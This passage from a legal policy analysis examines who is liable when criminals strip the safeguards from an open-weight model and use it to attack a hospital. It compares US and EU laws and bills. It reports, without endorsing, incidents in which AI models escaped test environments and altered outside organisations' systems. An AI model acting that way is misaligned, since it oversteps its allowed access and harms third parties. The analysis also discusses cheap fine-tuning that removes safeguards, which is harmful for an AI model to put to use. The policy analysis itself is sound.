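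Supporters also pointed out that negligence law already applied to careless developers. That is mostly right, and it makes the bill less radical than many critics claimed. But the bill would still have added a great deal, because the Attorney General could have asked a court to block a release that posed an unreasonable risk, while a negligence claim normally requires an injury.

### Newsom's veto

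In his veto message, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis of a later bill, Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating advanced AI, but he objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He criticized the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models, which he said could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also criticized it for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, so that even basic functions of a large model would face strict standards.

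Newsom's point about size has some merit for open-weight models. A developer that spent $90 million to match the test model's hacking skill would have escaped all of the bill's duties on developers, although its weights would be just as useful to the criminals. To fix this, the bill would have had to cover more publishers. Newsom's reasons therefore give little support to an exemption for open models, even though many opponents of the bill wanted one.

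### The state laws that followed

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that later state bills moved from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy. Newsom signed California's SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The table compares these two laws with SB 1047 and the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025.

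| Measure | When a modifier takes on the developer's duties | What the publisher owes for the stranger's copy | Who can sue under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | It fine-tunes with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, for over $10 million | Reasonable care before release | Attorney General |
| SB 53 (law) | It has itself used, or plans to use, more than 10^26 operations | Nothing specific to the copy | Attorney General |
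| RAISE Act (law) | As in SB 53 | Nothing specific to the copy | Attorney General |
| AI LEAD Act (bill) | It deploys a system that it has substantially modified, or intentionally misuses one | Damages, if the design was defective or the publisher was careless | Victims and governments |

Under SB 53, large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause more than fifty deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The hospital attack falls well below those thresholds. Even after a bigger attack, the publisher would not be in breach unless it had broken its own plan, misled the public or failed to make a required report. The plan must cover the security of unreleased weights, but this does not prevent misuse once the company has released them.

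Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a company could comply while announcing that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks. A publisher could likewise state that it doesn't test for the removal of safeguards. That statement would not by itself violate SB 53, though it might hurt the publisher in a negligence suit, where the hospital could quote the plan to a jury.

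New York's legislature originally passed a bill that was closer to SB 1047 and banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble SB 53, and the amendments removed the ban. As a result, neither California nor New York makes anyone specifically responsible for a cheaply modified copy, and victims have only the tort claims they had before.

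### The federal proposals

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would create a federal product liability claim against developers and deployers of AI systems, which would settle the argument over whether software is a product. Under its rule on modification, a victim could also sue the person who modified the model or the criminals who used it, if they counted as deployers, but this helps little when nobody can find them. The victim would want to sue the developer that published the model, and would still have to prove a defect or carelessness. A modifier's liability does not automatically excuse the original developer, though the developer would surely argue that the modifier had turned its model into a different product.

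The bill would also require foreign providers to register an agent in the United States, which would make it easier to sue Chinese publishers, though not necessarily to collect damages from them. A later draft from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office continues the bill's approach to liability, with the same headings on developer and deployer liability.

The computing threshold in Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act could cover the wrong person. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the July version sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, "counting the original training run and any subsequent substantial modification", and defines a developer as anyone who has trained such a model. Someone who spent $5,000 on fine-tuning to remove the safeguards from a model already over the threshold might therefore become a frontier developer, if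 removing safeguards is a substantial modification and fine-tuning counts as training. SB 53 avoids this because its threshold depends on how much computing the person has used.

The bipartisan SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the current federal proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the discussion draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous releases. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

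The public descriptions of the draft do not establish some critics' claim that it would make publishers liable for later fine-tuned versions of their models. Hashim and colleagues do not mention fine-tuned copies. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) does not mention them either, and emphasizes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models.

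The critics would be right if a fine-tuned copy still counts as the publisher's model and "unintended" means unintended by the publisher. The publisher would then owe the hospital damages, since it never wanted anyone to attack a hospital. If "unintended" means that nobody asked for the action, the hospital has no claim under this rule, because the criminals asked for what the model did.

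## Exemptions and safe harbors for open-source models

The American bills mostly treat open and closed models alike. The European Union's AI Act gives open-source models a narrow exemption that would not help the publisher in the test case. The Act leaves victims' lawsuits to other laws, including a new EU directive on defective products that covers releases after 9 December 2026.

### What the AI Act exempts

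The EU AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a working product that contains a model, such as a chatbot. According to *Article 2* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act does not apply to open-source systems unless they are high-risk, fall under its bans or have to meet its transparency rules, for example because they talk to people.

The exemptions for models are much narrower. Article 53(2), whose current text appears in the European Commission's *Article 53*, removes two documentation duties. Article 54(6) exempts publishers outside the EU from appointing a representative there. Neither exemption applies to a model that poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

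| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and summarize the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | Yes |

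The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) justify the exemptions partly by the benefits of open models to research and the economy. They also reason that a publisher that releases the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, has already been fairly transparent. That transparency is a good reason to waive paperwork but has no bearing on how dangerous the model is. A recital to the AI Act says that regulators may find it harder to enforce the rules once an open-source model has been released.

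A publisher can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is not among the most capable. That would be hard to argue for the test model, which used twenty times the threshold. The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its 2026 priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). A modest increase would restore the exemption for some smaller models but not for this one.

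Many open-weight models would fail the exemption's licence conditions. The Commission's guidelines require that anyone be free to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence fails if it limits use to research, charges for commercial use or, like Meta's Llama licences, makes companies with very many users ask for separate permission. A publisher may prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety and may verify who downloads the model. But the licence must let recipients pass on copies, so verification screens only those who get the model directly from the publisher.

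### When a modifier takes over the duties

The final version of SB 1047 set a fixed computing threshold for modifiers, whereas the Commission treats a modifier as the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For the test model, that is about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, or $67 million at the publisher's price. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a systemic-risk model drops to a third of 10^25 operations, or about $3.3 million. The stranger spent $5,000, which is far below both thresholds.

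The Commission argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, and the cheap removal of safeguards is among the most foreseeable. So the provider should presumably consider it when assessing the model's risks.

The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much more dangerous the modification makes it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research on techniques for improving finished models, most of which raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computing would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. The one-third test is only indicative, and the Commission's underlying criterion is a significant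 change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore treat someone whose modification falls below the one-third threshold as a provider, but this would do little good if nobody can find that person.

### A new ban in 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments left the exemptions in Articles 2 and 53 unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that they postponed most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. They also banned certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent.

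This ban also covers open-source systems. A provider breaks it by marketing a system that foreseeably produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. The safeguards must withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". If people get around them anyway, the provider must take corrective steps that are reasonable given how it released the system, so it does not have to recall copies it cannot reach.

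A similar rule for hacking might not help the hospital. The publisher would argue that fine-tuning away the safeguards is a significant technical modification, however easy it is, while the hospital would reply that an afternoon's work is not significant. Excusing publishers from planning for the removal of safeguards makes less sense as removal gets easier.

### Fines but no damages

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the publisher in the test case never tried to remove the model's safeguards itself, the Commission could argue that the publisher neglected its duty to test the model as an attacker would. The Commission can also demand that a provider withdraw a model, but it cannot demand that people who have already downloaded the model delete their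 copies.

The Act gives victims, including the hospital network and the patient, no claim for damages, and the Commission's guidelines expressly do not apply to liability law. The Act does let people complain to regulators and, in some cases, demand an explanation of a decision made with AI. A company that builds on a general-purpose model can also report the model's provider through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

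### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets victims claim damages without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It treats software as a product and its developer as a manufacturer, according to the text in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*. US courts have not settled whether software is a product. The directive excludes mere information, including source code, and a publisher might argue that weights are only information until somebody runs them. That argument seems weak, since a user can run the weights without first converting them, but courts have yet to consider it.

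The publisher is more likely to benefit from the exclusion for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects a volunteer who uploads a model, but a company that charges nothing may still be acting commercially. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data sometimes counts as commercial activity. It is not clear from the directive whether the exclusion covers a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services, and heise's *Software providers beware* reports that the scope of the exclusion is still under discussion.

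A company that builds free software into a product and sells that product is liable for defects in the software, even when the volunteer who wrote it is not. If the software's developer was also acting commercially, the victim can sue both. This works well when a diagnostic tool containing an open-weight model is faulty, because the patient can sue the company that sold it. In the test case, the criminals ran the model themselves, so if the exclusion protects the publisher, the patient has no other manufacturer to sue.

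Suppose the hospital is in France and the publisher released the weights commercially in January 2027. The directive compensates only natural persons (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*, 2024), so the hospital network has no claim under it for its $600 million. The patient can claim for the injury but has to prove a defect and a causal link. A court may presume either if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

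A court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory EU product safety rules that protect against the kind of harm the victim suffered. The patient could try to use the AI Act to trigger this presumption, arguing that the publisher broke such a rule by failing to test the model as the Act requires. The publisher would reply that the Act's duties for general-purpose models are not product safety rules.

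The attack itself would not excuse the publisher, because the directive keeps a manufacturer fully liable when a defect and someone else's act together cause the damage. The stranger's fine-tuning gives the publisher a better defense, since a manufacturer is not liable for a defect that probably did not exist when it released the product. The patient would answer that the model was defective from the start because anyone could remove its safeguards for $5,000. Arguing that nobody knows how to make safeguards that last would probably not help the publisher, because the directive's defense for the state of technical knowledge covers defects that nobody could have discovered, and researchers have known about this one for years.

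The patient could still lose. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court might find that they are not entitled to expect tamper-proof safeguards when hardly any model has them.

Amazon published Ergo's weights eight days before the new directive's start date, so that release probably falls under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software.

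### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have helped the hospital network more because it covered companies as well as individuals. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered developers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and could have presumed a causal link between a developer's fault and what its system did. Without the directive, the network has to rely on the negligence law of whichever member state hears the case.

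Some members of the European Parliament want new legislation. In Jahangir's (2026) podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute names Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss among those who have pointed to gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, maintains that the AI Act can deal with the risks of autonomous agents. Even if she is right, that does not settle who pays for any harm. The calls for legislation follow incidents in which AI agents got into outside organizations' systems during testing, so a new proposal, like most of the bills in Congress, might do little for victims of misuse.

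### Conditional protection in the United States

Two US proposals from 2025 would have directly limited lawsuits against developers that took certain precautions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect a developer from civil suits over errors its AI makes when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use it to serve clients. In return, the developer would have to publish details of how the model works and warn professionals about its limits. The rationale is that a trained professional can catch the model's mistakes before they harm anyone. No such professional is involved in the hospital attack, so the publisher would get no protection.

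California's SB 813 was broader. As Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it, the bill would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers a defense to suits over personal injury and property damage. Governor Newsom signed a later version in September 2026, so the original defense is best treated as a proposal rather than as California law.

The certification safe harbor would have been a poor fit for open-weight models. A certifier can keep checking a hosted model and withdraw the certificate if the safeguards fail, but anyone can modify an open-weight model once its weights are public. If the certificate depended only on how the model behaved as shipped, a hospital attacked using a modified version could lose its claim because of a test that had nothing to do with the attack.

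A certifier could avoid this by removing a model's safeguards itself and testing the model without them. Protection would be much easier to justify for a publisher whose model had passed such a test. Offering protection would also encourage publishers to run the test, which ordinary negligence law may discourage.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) also proposes a "safe harbor for open weights", but it would protect labs from antitrust law if they commit to regular open releases.

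### Whether duties should follow control

Supporters of special treatment for open models argue that the law should not hold people responsible for what they cannot control. Slater writes in *Supporting Openness & Safety* (2026) that "obligations should reflect an actor's actual knowledge and control". Slater opposes broad duties on developers to monitor and control what others do with their work, but does not want a general exemption.

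Slater's example is a California law that requires operating systems to report their users' ages to apps. Volunteers who maintain versions of Linux, a free operating system, often have no central user accounts and could not comply. Legislators therefore exempted anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets others copy, modify and redistribute it. The exemption was sensible, but it works because most people use an operating system from a company, such as Apple, that can still comply. If the law excused the publisher in the hospital case, no company further down the chain could do the publisher's job, because the criminals ran the model on their own machines.

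Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source publishing software Drupal, develops the principle in *Responsibility follows control* on dri.es. The Drupal project is not responsible for a fraudulent website merely because the fraudster used its code, but it controls how it handles reports of security flaws. For AI, Buytaert would make developers responsible for testing and release, product builders for the permissions they give a model, and users for deliberate misuse.

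That is a good principle, but it supports liability for a careless release rather than an exemption. Only the publisher could choose what to test and when to publish. Buytaert accepts that release is effectively irreversible and that, for a very dangerous model, it could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control. Someone about to lose control of something dangerous should arguably take more care beforehand.

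Williams and colleagues similarly expect that governments will have to make original developers reduce the risks of later modification, even though those developers cannot predict every change. The control argument holds, however, against duties to monitor or recall copies, because a publisher cannot perform them. It also counts against strict liability for a publisher that made every decision within its control responsibly.

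### Whether the benefits justify an exemption

In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organizations signed an open letter defending open-weight models. According to Slater, they argued that open weights widen access, strengthen competition, give users more control and improve security. They asked for targeted measures against genuine risks instead of sweeping restrictions. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open weights, since people who run their own models need chips, but the benefits the letter describes are real.

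In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea but opposes exempting them from the Trump administration's voluntary safety reviews, which apparently leave out open-weight models. When Meta tested Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, the model got out of its test environment and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy argues that this is no reason to test it less rigorously.

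A common objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless if anyone can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards too, by fine-tuning it through the developer's service. This is true, but the comparison is weak because the developer of a closed model can notice the fine-tuning and close the account. A better answer is that publishers should also test the model without its safeguards. MacCarthy cites a researcher who asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. The example does not show that the instructions would work.

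Anthropic takes a middle position. According to Buytaert, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told critics that the company did not want a ban. Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory testing of sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has an interest in stricter rules for its open competitors. But the testing would also apply to Anthropic, and it would not cover most open models.

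Choi's point that a charity's gift can be useful and still careless applies here. Under an exemption, a publisher would not have to show that the benefits of a release outweighed the risks, even when the benefits were small or a slightly later release would have kept nearly all of them.

### Whether liability would leave the field to China

The remaining argument for an exemption is that liability would lead American companies to stop publishing weights while Chinese companies continued. This argument is weaker against negligence than against strict liability, because a publisher that adds little to what is already available can use that fact in its defense. Buytaert similarly proposes that before blocking any release, governments ask whether the restriction would reduce the danger or merely shift access to another country.

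The Manhattan Institute attributes American labs' reluctance to publish even older models partly to distillation, in which a competitor trains a smaller model to copy a better one. Fear of lawsuits does not seem to be the labs' main reason. An exemption from liability would not remove the worry about distillation, so it might lead to fewer new American releases than its supporters hope.

MacCarthy would apply the same rules to every model on the US market, wherever its developer is based. The government could order American hosts and cloud companies to drop a model that failed its safety tests. Determined criminals could still find a copy, but ordinary businesses would stop using it, and its developer would lose much of the reward for publishing it. MacCarthy compares the proposal to gun control, which some criminals evade. The comparison overstates how well the proposal would work, because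 a file is easier to copy than a gun, and one remaining copy of the weights would be enough for the attack on the hospital.

MacCarthy therefore also wants an agreement with China on narrow dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, with access to the American market as leverage. The EU already uses its market in a milder way, by giving Chinese companies that offer systemic-risk models there the same duties under the AI Act as American ones, including appointing a representative in the EU.
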